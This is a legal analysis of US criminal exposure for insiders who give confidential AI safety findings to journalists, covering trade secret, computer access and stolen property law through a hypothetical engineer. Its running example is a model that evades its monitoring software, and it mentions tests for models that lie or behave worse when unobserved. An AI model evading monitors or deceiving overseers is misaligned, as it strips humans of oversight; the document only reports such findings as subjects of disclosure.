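# Criminal liability for insiders who disclose non-classified AI safety information to the press

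## What non-classified safety information is and which acts can be crimes

Companies that build advanced AI models ("developers") learn much about the dangers of those models that they never publish. They test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it lies to its users, and whether it behaves worse when it appears to be unobserved. They also write reports when something goes wrong. Government bodies that test models before release hold similar material. Much of this material is non-classified safety information, which means the holder keeps it confidential but no government has classified it.

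An insider who gives such information to a journalist is a source, and the act is a press disclosure, as opposed to a report to a manager, a lawyer, a regulator or an outside evaluator. A source may lose a job, face a lawsuit or, in some cases, go to prison. The consequences depend only partly on what the information reveals. In the United States, they also depend on whose information it was, how the source obtained it, whether the source handed over documents or only described the information, and what the source later told investigators.

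### Classified, controlled and company-confidential information

"Classified" is a legal status, and a narrower one than the everyday word suggests. President Obama set out the rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). They still governed classification in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a notice from the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system. Four conditions must all hold. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must belong to the US government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. It must fall into one of eight listed categories. And the official must be able to identify or describe some damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The expected damage sets the level: Confidential,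 Secret or Top Secret. (The lowest level has nothing to do with the word "confidential" on a company memo.)

Findings about AI would easily fit the listed categories, which include technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. But most of a developer's safety findings don't meet the ownership condition, because the government neither owns nor controls the information a company produces by testing its own model on its own machines for its own purposes. Information about nuclear weapons is an exception. The National Archives' *CUI Glossary* gives the Atomic Energy Act as a second legal basis for classification, and that Act covers data on the design of atomic weapons regardless of who produced it. A test transcript in which a model worked out part of a bomb design might therefore be classified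 even if no official had ever seen it.

Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is a tier below classified information. It consists of information that the federal government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. One category, general proprietary business information, bears directly on AI testing. According to the National Archives' *CUI Category* entry, it includes a company's trade secrets, its product research and development, and the performance specifications of existing and future products. A CUI marking does not by itself make disclosure a crime. Any penalties come from the laws underlying each category.

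The rest is company-confidential information. The National Archives expressly excludes from CUI any information that a private organization keeps in its own systems and neither received from the government nor created for it. Contracts and company policies set the limits on disclosing this information, and a typical confidentiality agreement covers almost everything unpublished that an employee learns at work. Some of this information may also be a trade secret, though much of it probably is not. A trade secret is, roughly, information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret.

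The same test result can fall into any of these categories, depending on who produced it and for whom. Suppose a developer finds that its model can hide its actions from monitoring software. The result on the developer's own servers is company-confidential. If the developer sends it to a federal agency, the agency's copy will probably be CUI, while the developer's copy remains company-confidential. If an intelligence agency runs the same test in a classified programme, its results may be classified. The same distinctions apply to incident reports, safety memos and training methods, although training methods differ from the others in that a competitor could use them.

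### How government testing complicates the line

Federal officials now see a lot of developers' information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier ones. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers were supplying versions with weakened safeguards.

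Little of what the testers find now reaches the public. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, though it kept testing internally, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Shortly before, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) had directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, on terms that include confidentiality and nondisclosure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that September that neither the government nor the companies have to release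 the results of these reviews or say who took part.

A dispute over the framework shows how uncertain the boundary of classification can be. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The office cited several exemptions for the seven-page framework, including the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified material. It cited the same exemption for 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access, though the companies presumably had copies too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the claims are sound.

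The classification order gives some grounds for doubting such claims but fewer ways to act on the doubt. In it, Obama barred officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, and told them not to classify where there is significant doubt about the need. But a document that is unclassified when an official first reads it may be classified later. The order lets an agency do this even after someone has requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act, if a senior official personally takes part in the decision or directs it. Authorised holders can challenge a classification internally, but the panel that hears final appeals had more than 1,200 waiting in August 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office attributed over half of them to agencies missing their deadlines.

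### Dismissal, civil suits and criminal charges

Breaking a confidentiality agreement is a breach of contract, which is not in itself a crime, though people often call it "breaking the law." The employer can dismiss the employee, sue, or both, but only a public prosecutor can bring a criminal case.

| Consequence | Who brings it | What they must prove | What the source can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
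| Dismissal | The employer | In most private US jobs, nothing, unless a law or contract forbids the reason | The job, and sometimes unvested pay or shares |
| Suit for breach of contract | Usually the developer | That the source more likely than not broke a binding promise and caused loss | Money to cover the loss; a court may also order the source to stop disclosing and return documents |
| Suit for another civil wrong, such as misuse of a trade secret | Usually the developer | Each element of the wrong, again as more likely than not | Damages, sometimes increased for wilful and malicious conduct, and similar court orders |
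| Criminal charge | A federal or state prosecutor | Every element of the offence, including the required state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Liberty, a fine and a clean record |

Disclosing national defense information, one of the more serious federal offences, carries up to 10 years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Law and Leaks to the Press*. Separately, an agency may discipline a government employee for a leak whatever the nature of the information, though whistleblower law may give some relief.

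One disclosure can lead to several of these consequences independently. A developer may sue a former employee even after a jury has acquitted them, because the civil standard of proof is lower. A developer that does not want a prosecution cannot stop a prosecutor from pursuing one. The confidentiality agreement can also be evidence in a criminal case, where it may help to show that the company tried to keep the information secret and that the employee knew this.

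An employer can dismiss staff over a suspected disclosure without proving it to anyone, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows. The company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They were suspected of passing details of internal model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, and the company's security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones. The three denied breaking any rules and said the company had put its corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, in a statement that the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers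 after 'significant breach of trust'* printed at length. The Free Press Journal also noted an arrest, only weeks earlier, over the alleged bugging of sensitive meetings at OpenAI. Unlike the dismissals, that is a matter for the criminal courts, where OpenAI would be at most a witness.

### No general crime of leaking

US law has no general crime of leaking and does not define the word. A patchwork of statutes protects the government's own secrets. Mulligan and Elsea (2023) surveyed them for Congress in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information*. Whether a statute applies depends on what the information is, who disclosed it, to whom and for what purpose, and how that person obtained it. Many of the statutes bind everyone, though some bind only government employees and others with authorised access. The best known, the Espionage Act of 1917, protects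 national defense information whether or not it is marked classified. Commentators often contrast these statutes with Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, which covers many classes of government information more broadly.

For a private company's information, the prosecutor has to rely instead on laws about trade secrets, computers, stolen property or the recording of conversations. None of these laws is specifically about talking to reporters. In practice the prosecutor must divide the leak into separate acts and find an offence that fits at least one of them. The source obtained the information, perhaps by reading it as part of the job, copying files or making a recording, then disclosed it, and may later have answered investigators' questions. One of these acts can be a crime even if the others are not.

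A good motive does not remove the criminal risk. Prosecutors have charged people who said they wanted to inform the public about government programmes, and Mulligan and Elsea found that no one had been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified an otherwise unlawful disclosure. They also found that the United States had never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for receiving and publishing leaked information. Both findings date from 2023 and concern government secrets, but they suggest that the criminal risk of a press disclosure falls mostly on the source.

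### The engineer and the evaluator

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a US developer learns that a model in internal tests found a way to act without setting off the software that monitors it for misbehaviour. The finding is confidential, but the engineer thinks the public ought to know and does five things.

- Act A: the engineer describes the finding to a reporter, without handing over any document.
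- Act B: the engineer gives the reporter the internal memo of results.
- Act C: the engineer gives the reporter a version of the memo that also reveals how the developer trained the model.
- Act D: the engineer gives the reporter a secret recording of a meeting.
- Act E: the engineer denies all of it to FBI agents.

Act A involves only memory and speech. It raises the questions of whether a prosecutor can treat the bare fact that a safety test went badly as a trade secret, and whether telling somebody about it counts as taking one. Act B adds a document, so it also raises questions about what the engineer did before the reporter saw anything. These include whether the engineer had permission to open the file, and whether it matters that the permission was for work or that the engineer sent a copy to a personal account.

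Act C is harder to condemn than it looks. The training method is worth money to a competitor, and the reporter could perhaps have told the story without it, but commercially valuable details cannot always be separated from safety information. The leak inquiry at OpenAI reportedly began with an article about a new model, Astra, whose design was said to improve performance while making the model's reasoning steps harder for humans to see. A competitor could find that design useful for the same reason that someone worried about oversight would find it dangerous. How should the law treat such a detail, and does it help the engineer that they did not want to benefit a competitor?

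For act D, the first question is whether making the recording was lawful, which may depend on who was in the room and where the room was. Act E, the denial, discloses nothing. The questions there are whether it can be a crime if none of the earlier acts was, and whether saying nothing would have been safer.

Two kinds of legal protection could apply to all five. An immunity means that nobody can hold a person liable for a given disclosure. Retaliation protection only forbids an employer to punish the person for it, and does not by itself stop a prosecutor. Either would protect someone who talks to a reporter only if it covers disclosures to the press.

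Suppose instead that the source is a government evaluator, say at CAISI, who finds the same flaw while testing the model before release and does the same five things. The memo is now probably CUI, and may contain the developer's secrets and the government's conclusions. Do laws that bind only officials make act A a crime for the evaluator when it would not be one for the engineer? Could an unclassified finding about a model's ability to escape monitoring count as national defense information? Would the evaluator's liability change if the agency classified the results a week after the conversation with the reporter?

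## When giving a safety document to a journalist is trade secret theft

Trade secret theft is the federal crime closest to what the hypothetical engineer did. Congress created it in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, as 18 U.S.C. § 1832, with a maximum of 10 years in prison per count. It applies to anyone, so a prosecutor could use it against the government evaluator too. But Congress wrote it for people who take a company's secrets so that they or someone else can profit. A source who only wants to warn the public will usually have a good defence, though it weakens as the material becomes more useful to a competitor.

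### What the prosecutor must prove

According to the University of Iowa's *18 U.S.C. § 1832. Theft of trade secrets*, the defendant must have intended to convert a trade secret "to the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner thereof", and must have intended to injure an owner of the secret or known that the offence would do so. The defendant must also have knowingly committed one of a long list of acts, which includes taking, copying, uploading, sending or communicating the information without authorisation. The statute also covers attempts and conspiracies.

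The secret must also relate to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce. Congress loosened this requirement in 2012, after an appeals court overturned the conviction of the Goldman Sachs programmer Sergey Aleynikov. An AI model that a company plans to sell easily qualifies as such a product.

| What the prosecutor must prove | Act A: describing the finding | Act B: handing over the memo of results | Act C: handing over the memo with the training method |
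|---|---|---|---|
| The information is a trade secret | Doubtful | Doubtful for the conclusions, arguable for the test methods | Probably |
| The source acted knowingly | Usually easy to prove | Usually easy to prove | Usually easy to prove |
| The source had no authorisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The source intended an economic benefit for someone other than the owner | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not, unless the source wanted competitors to use the method |
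| The source intended or knew of injury to the owner | Disputed, if the only injury is bad publicity | Disputed, for the same reason | Probably |

Being authorised to read a memo for work gives the engineer little help, because that permission does not cover sending it to a newspaper. The offence includes communicating a secret, so act A does not require a document. Federal judges in California and the other western states can instruct jurors using the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, under which information that an employee has only memorised may still be a trade secret if it meets the definition.

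Prosecutors can also easily prove in most cases that the source acted knowingly. A source who had opened a memo marked "restricted" would struggle to deny knowing that it was secret, though one who honestly believed that the company had already published the finding would have a defence. A defence lawyer would also stress that knowing something is secret is not quite the same as knowing it is commercially valuable.

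### Whether a finding of danger is a trade secret

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), a trade secret can be any type of business, scientific or technical information, whether or not anyone has written it down (GovInfo, 2021). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The Justice Department called this definition "very broad" in a manual for prosecutors that it has since archived (U.S. Department of Justice, *1127. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*).

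Developers can usually show that they took reasonable measures to keep a document secret, but defendants have much more room to dispute that the information in it has economic value because it is secret. For example, it is unclear whether secrecy gives any economic value to the fact that a model evaded its monitoring software.

A prosecutor could argue that test results showing a flaw in a developer's model are valuable because they are secret. The tests cost money, and a competitor who read the results could look for the same flaw in its own models without paying for the research. A competitor's sales staff could show a news story about the flaw to the developer's customers, and the developer's sales may depend on those customers not knowing about it.

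The U.S. Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* weighs against the argument from lost sales. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides, and argued that the agency would be taking its property by disclosing the data or using it to assess competitors' products. The Court accepted that such data could be trade secrets, and that the government might have to pay for some of what it disclosed. But the justices added in a footnote that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors. If a disclosure revealed a product's harmful side effects, any fall in profits would come from consumers valuing the product less, and so could not be the taking of a trade secret.

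The footnote does not bind a court in a criminal case, because the justices were deciding when the Constitution requires compensation, and Congress wrote the criminal definition 12 years later. Still, the footnote's reasoning applies well to that definition. Since 2016 the federal definition has covered information unknown to people who could obtain economic value from it, rather than information unknown to the public. Customers who abandon a product after reading about its flaws are not obviously such people.

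On this view, much depends on how much detail the source gives. In act A, a competitor learns very little from the bare statement that a model evaded its monitor, especially since developers publish similar findings about their own models. A prosecutor has a stronger case if the engineer also explains how the model did it, in enough detail for someone to reproduce. The memo in act B may describe the design of the tests and the workings of the monitor, which could be trade secrets even if the conclusions are not, and the prosecutor needs only one secret in the document. In act C, the training method is the sort of information the law plainly protects.

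The pesticide law in the Monsanto case offers one way to separate conclusions from methods. Congress made the results of safety tests available to the public but withheld manufacturing processes and the identity of certain ingredients, unless the agency found disclosure necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. Section 1832 has no such rule, so a jury would have to draw the line itself, perhaps within a single page.

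A developer's training method remains its trade secret when a government evaluator learns it, but the government's own conclusions about the model may not belong to the developer.

### Whether a newspaper's profit is an economic benefit

The requirement of an intended economic benefit is the best protection § 1832 offers a source. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, another page of the archived manual, tells prosecutors that someone who takes a trade secret without intending anybody to gain economically "cannot be prosecuted under § 1832". The manual does not bind courts, and a prosecutor today could depart from it. But it closely follows the statute's wording, and a defence lawyer would certainly quote it.

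The economic benefit could be the newspaper's, since an exclusive story helps it sell subscriptions and advertising. Congress wrote "anyone other than the owner" and made no exception for publishers. On this reading, nearly everyone who gives a story to a commercial newspaper, including an engineer, intends to benefit it economically.

That reading is arguable, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Congress required the defendant to *intend* the economic benefit, but wrote "intending or knowing" for the injury. A source may know that a newspaper will earn something from the story without aiming for that result. Judges sometimes let jurors infer intent from foreseeable results, so this distinction may not protect the source, but a court that disregarded it would have to explain why Congress used different words.

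The word "convert" is also a problem for the prosecutor. A competitor converts a training method to its economic benefit by training a model with it. A newspaper profits from its readers' interest in the story, which could be just as great if the information had no commercial value. If that profit were enough, the engineer's guilt might depend on whether the newspaper that received the memo was commercial or nonprofit. Congress is unlikely to have meant that, and courts generally resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

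A source could not use this argument if they took a fee for the documents, bet against the developer's shares before publication, or handed over the material as part of a move to a competitor. The prosecutor does not have to prove that money was the only motive, so a source who took a fee could still be convicted despite a sincere concern about safety.

A source who wants other companies to use the information faces a less obvious problem. Suppose the memo in act C describes a training method that makes models easier to monitor, and the engineer leaks the memo so that every developer will adopt the method. The motive is safety, but the engineer also intends to give competitors something valuable for free. This leak fits the statute better than one about a dangerous flaw, even though many people would find it at least as admirable.

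The economic-benefit argument works only against the criminal charge. A developer that sues under federal civil law for disclosure of a trade secret does not have to prove that the source intended anyone to benefit economically.

### Whether bad publicity is an injury

The injury requirement concerns what the source intended or knew, so the prosecutor does not have to show that the developer lost anything. In criminal law, knowing that something will happen ordinarily means being practically certain of it. An engineer who thought the story might or might not hurt the company did not know that it would cause injury.

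Many sources will have known that their story would harm the developer. After a story about a model that evades its monitor, the developer can lose customers and investors and miss a launch date, and some sources go to the press because they want to stop a launch. If an engineer told a friend in a message that the story would "force them to delay", the prosecutor could use it as evidence of that knowledge.

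The defence could return to the Monsanto footnote and argue that Congress meant only injury that comes from losing the secret's competitive value. News of a danger hurts a company's reputation whether or not it contains a trade secret. The wording of § 1832 is less helpful to the source here, because it refers to injuring the owner without limiting the type of injury. The footnote also helps less on this point than on the definition of a trade secret, since the Court was not discussing what counts as injury. A source would be unwise to rely on this argument alone.

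The dispute hardly matters in act C, because a competitor that copies the training method does the developer ordinary commercial harm. An engineer in the field would find it difficult to deny knowing that.

### Why the whistleblower immunity does not reach the press

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some whistleblowers immunity. Under § 1833(b), an individual cannot be held criminally or civilly liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, if they keep it under seal.

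A journalist is not on the list. The disclosure to an official can be "indirect", so the engineer might argue that a newspaper story indirectly alerts a regulator. But the disclosure must also be in confidence, and a reporter who protects the engineer's name still intends to publish the information. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, by contrast, has an exception for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

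The immunity has limits even for a source who avoids the press. The engineer must suspect a violation of law, and a model's ability to evade its monitor may not violate any. The immunity covers disclosures to American officials and lawyers, but not to foreign officials, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, or to private organisations that test models. It applies only to trade secret law, so it would not excuse breaking into a computer to get the memo.

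If the engineer gives the memo to a lawyer to report a suspected crime, then gives it to a reporter a week later, the immunity covers only the disclosure to the lawyer. A prosecutor might even use the second disclosure to argue that the first was not made solely to report a crime.

### The Ding case and the charges prosecutors bring

The best-known trade secret prosecution in the AI industry did not involve safety or the press. Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the data centres where it trains large models. From the spring of 2022, Ding copied text from internal documents into the notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about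 14,000 pages. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, prosecutors alleged that Ding was meanwhile building a start-up in China and told potential investors he could create an AI supercomputer replicating Google's technology.

Prosecutors divided the material into seven categories of trade secret and brought two charges for each, theft under § 1832 and economic espionage under § 1831, which has a maximum sentence of 15 years. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent of one. The benefit need not be economic, and prosecutors need not show that the defendant intended to injure the owner.

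At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets and that the government was turning Google's employee rules into criminal laws (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and his start-up (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

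On 20 August, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had evidence that Ding hoped in late 2023 to make money from the Chinese government, but he had done most of the copying by spring 2023. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no indication that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in that government.

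Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a systematic and brazen theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The defence had argued that Google suffered no actual loss, which bore on the length of the sentence but did not affect the convictions. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

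The case shows that copying files can complete the offence before anyone else sees them, if the person already has the required intent. Chhabria would not use Ding's intent in the autumn to prove his intent in the spring. An engineer who saved a memo for work and decided months later to leak it therefore did not necessarily commit a crime by saving it. But sending it to the reporter is a separate act, and a prosecutor could try to prove that the engineer had the required intent when sending it.

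Economic espionage is a remote risk for most press sources. Publishing a valuable training method could help a laboratory controlled by a foreign government, but the prosecutor would have to prove that the source intended or knew that it would, and the Ding ruling suggests that courts will want real evidence. The question is harder when the source gives the document to a state-owned foreign broadcaster, because the broadcaster might itself count as an organisation of a foreign government, and the benefit to it could be something other than money.

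The other recent charges also involve people who wanted to profit. Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, was sentenced to 87 months in prison after selling national security software for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors used § 1832 in that case too.

### A leak to a blogger

The case of Alex Kibkalo comes closer to a press disclosure. The FBI alleged in its complaint that Kibkalo, a software architect at Microsoft, gave a French technology blogger unreleased Windows 8 updates and an internal software kit in 2012 (Associated Press, *Ex-Microsoft worker accused of trade-secret leaks (Update)*, 2014). The blogger was known for posting screenshots of unreleased versions of Windows. CIO reported that Kibkalo's motive was a grudge over a poor performance review, and nothing suggests that the blogger paid him.

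The rest of the complaint makes the case less damaging to the economic-benefit argument than it first appears. The software kit was part of Microsoft's system for preventing piracy, and Kibkalo allegedly encouraged the blogger to share it with people who might write code for a fake activation server. The blogger also admitted to selling Windows Server activation keys on eBay. A prosecutor could therefore point to an economic benefit different from a news site's income. Kibkalo pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the point, and he received three months in prison, as The Register reported in *Windows 8 leaker gets three months, booted back to Russia* (2014).

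None of these defendants gave a trade secret only to a journalist, and no prosecution of such a source has been found. This is weak evidence that no such prosecution exists, because the cases here are few and prominent, and a case that ends in a quick guilty plea may attract little attention.

### California's broader intent requirement

Most of the leading US developers have their headquarters in California, where a state prosecutor could instead charge trade secret theft under Penal Code § 499c. The required intent is different. The prosecutor must show that the defendant meant to deprive the owner of control over the secret, or to appropriate it for their own use or someone else's. The prosecutor does not have to show that anyone would benefit economically, or that the defendant intended or knew of an injury to the owner.

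This removes the argument that helps the source most under federal law. Publishing a secret ends the owner's control over it, and a prosecutor could argue that the source intended that result. The prosecutor could also call the newspaper's reporting a "use" by another person, whether or not the newspaper made money. The source could reply that the aim was to inform the public about a danger and that the owner's loss of control over the memo was only a side effect, but this defence is weaker than the federal one.

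California's definition of a trade secret may be less favourable to the insider too. It covers information that has independent economic value because it is not generally known "to the public" or to others who could profit from it. The words "to the public" give a prosecutor some basis for arguing that a finding of danger is valuable because customers have not heard about it. The reasoning in the Monsanto footnote would still count against that argument, since it concerns what makes a secret valuable.

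The form of the disclosure matters more in California than under § 1832. Several of the acts listed in § 499c involve an "article" containing the secret, such as a document. They include fraudulently appropriating an article entrusted to the defendant, and copying one in breach of a relationship of trust. Acts B and C could fit those descriptions. Act A would have to count as stealing, taking or using the secret itself, but that is a strained description of a conversation from memory. The engineer who only talks is therefore in a much better position than the one who hands over the memo, and the one who hands over the training method is in the worst position.

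## Charges for copying files, accessing computers and recording meetings

Trade secret charges depend on what a document contains and why the source disclosed it. A prosecutor who cannot prove those things may instead consider charges based on how the source got the material, under laws on computers, stolen property, fraud and eavesdropping. Some of these laws apply even to information with no commercial value.

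### Opening a file for a forbidden reason

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding the access they have. The second part is the one that matters to employees. Under the Act's definition, quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021), a person exceeds authorised access by using it to get information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The Justice Department long argued that this covered people who were allowed to open a file but did so for a forbidden reason. If that were right, the engineer would commit a federal computer crime in act B by opening the memo in order to leak it.

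The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used a valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money, which department policy forbade. Six justices held that he had not violated the Act, because it does not cover people who "have improper motives for obtaining information that is otherwise available to them" (quoted in IPWatchdog, 2021). A user exceeds authorised access only by entering parts of the computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases.

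Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion relied heavily on the word "so" in the definition. Barrett read "entitled so to obtain" as entitled to obtain by using that computer, whatever the reason, while the government read it as entitled in those particular circumstances. Barrett also pointed out that the government's reading would make it a crime for an employee to send a personal email from a work computer against company rules. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito (Wayne, 2021, *Supreme Court Rules in Van Buren v. United States*). Thomas argued that permission to use someone's property usually depends on the purpose, giving the example of a valet, who may drive a car to park it but not for a joyride.

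*Van Buren* protects the engineer or the government evaluator who opens the memo in a folder their account can normally reach, even if they already intend to leak it. It does not protect someone who gets past a restriction to reach the file.

The difficult cases involve restrictions set only by contract or policy. Suppose the memo is in a folder that anyone at the company can open, but a policy reserves the folder for the safety team. The majority expressly left open whether such restrictions can put a file off-limits or whether only technical barriers count. In 2022 the Justice Department directed prosecutors to bring "exceeds authorised access" cases only where code or configuration separates the restricted files from the rest of the computer, but a later administration can change that policy. It may be harder to say whether the memo was off-limits if an internal AI assistant can read more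 files than the engineer can and hands over the memo when asked.

A source who has already left the company is in a much worse position. After David Nosal left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and it revoked his login, he and former colleagues used a current employee's login to get data for a competing business. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in 2016 that this was access without authorisation, according to the law firm Proskauer's *United States v. Nosal, 2016 WL 3608752 (9th Cir. 2016)* (2016). Nosal received a year and a day in prison. A dismissed engineer who borrows a colleague's password to fetch the memo would have difficulty distinguishing their case from Nosal's, even with a very different motive.

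The basic offence of obtaining information carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the defendant acted for financial gain or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information was worth more than $5,000.

### California's broader computer law

California's computer crime law could apply to the engineer even where *Van Buren* rules out a federal charge. Penal Code § 502(c)(2) punishes anyone who "[k]nowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data" from a computer (quoted in Blavin 2015, *Scope of computer crime law upturned*). "Without permission" comes after "accesses" and seems to apply to the taking, copying or use. On that reading, an employee who is allowed to open a file can still commit a crime by copying it without permission.

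The Ninth Circuit adopted that reading in *United States v. Christensen* (2016). Mark Arneson, a Los Angeles police officer, had looked people up in police databases for the Hollywood private investigator Anthony Pellicano. The court threw out Arneson's federal convictions for computer fraud and unauthorised computer access because the circuit had already adopted the narrow view of the federal Act that the Supreme Court later confirmed. But it upheld racketeering and identity theft convictions that could rest on the state computer offence instead. The judges reasoned that "access" in the California law includes logging in with a valid password and then misusing the information. If access itself had to be unauthorised, they said, the words "without permission" would be redundant.

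State courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law, and they had already disagreed with one another. According to the legal news service JD Supra, in *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007) the state Court of Appeal took unauthorised access to mean breaking into a computer, whereas the earlier decision in *Gilbert v. City of Sunnyvale* (2005) emphasised the use of data without permission. An engineer's lawyer would rely on *Chrisman* and on Barrett's worry about turning every breach of workplace policy into a crime. The statute partly addresses that worry by exempting acts reasonably necessary to an employee's work, but the exemption does not cover sending a memo to a reporter.

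If *Christensen* is right, § 502 is probably the easiest charge to prove against the engineer in act B. The prosecutor would have to show that the engineer knowingly accessed the company's computer and copied or used data without permission, but not that the memo was valuable, that anyone would profit, or that the engineer wanted to hurt the developer. For the same reason, act C is no more criminal than act B under this law, although disclosing the training method might well affect the sentence, which can be up to three years. Act A could also violate § 502 if the engineer looked up the finding on a company computer and then described it, because the law covers using data as well as copying it. Applying it to a conversation would take a very broad reading of the law, and the charge would fail if the engineer had been told about the finding in person by a colleague.

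The engineer's best defence is permission. A developer that tells its staff they may discuss safety research with outsiders has arguably given some permission, though that policy would not obviously cover handing over internal memos.

### Copied files and stolen goods

The main federal law on stolen property, the National Stolen Property Act (18 U.S.C. § 2314), is a poor fit for digital files such as a leaked memo. It punishes anyone who moves "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth at least $5,000 across state or national borders, knowing that they were stolen. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison.

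The leading case is *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). On his last day as a programmer at Goldman Sachs in 2009, Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of source code for the bank's high-frequency trading system to a server in Germany. Prosecutors won convictions at trial under both the trade secret law and the stolen property law. The Second Circuit, whose territory includes New York, reversed both. On the stolen property charge, it held that source code is purely intangible, and that a thief must take something tangible from the owner before there are any stolen "goods". Goldman still had its code, and Aleynikov had not taken a disk or document belonging to the bank. Storing the code later on his own devices did not change the result.

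Congress responded with the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012, which extended the trade secret law to products that a company uses internally, such as a trading system. The Act did not change the word "goods" in the stolen property law, so under Aleynikov that law still does not cover emailing a file.

The result depends heavily on the medium. Samarth Agrawal, a trader at Société Générale, printed the bank's trading code on office paper and took it home to New Jersey. The Second Circuit upheld his stolen property conviction in 2013 because the bank's paper was tangible. In act B, an engineer who photographs the memo with their own phone has probably not taken any goods. One who carries the developer's printed copy over a state line might have, if the prosecutor can show that it was worth $5,000. A method for training a leading model could easily be worth that much, while a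 few pages reporting that a monitor failed are much harder to price, so the document in act C is riskier to carry out on paper.

State law can also apply where federal law does not. New York prosecutors charged Aleynikov again after his release from federal custody, under a state law on copying secret scientific material. That law required a "tangible reproduction", and in 2018 New York's highest court held that the copy on the German server was one, because it took up physical space on the hardware.

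### Leaks as wire fraud

Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for trade secret theft. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally took part in a scheme to defraud someone of money or property and used an interstate electronic communication to carry it out. An email usually satisfies the second requirement. Lawyers dispute whether confidential information is property and whether giving it away is fraud.

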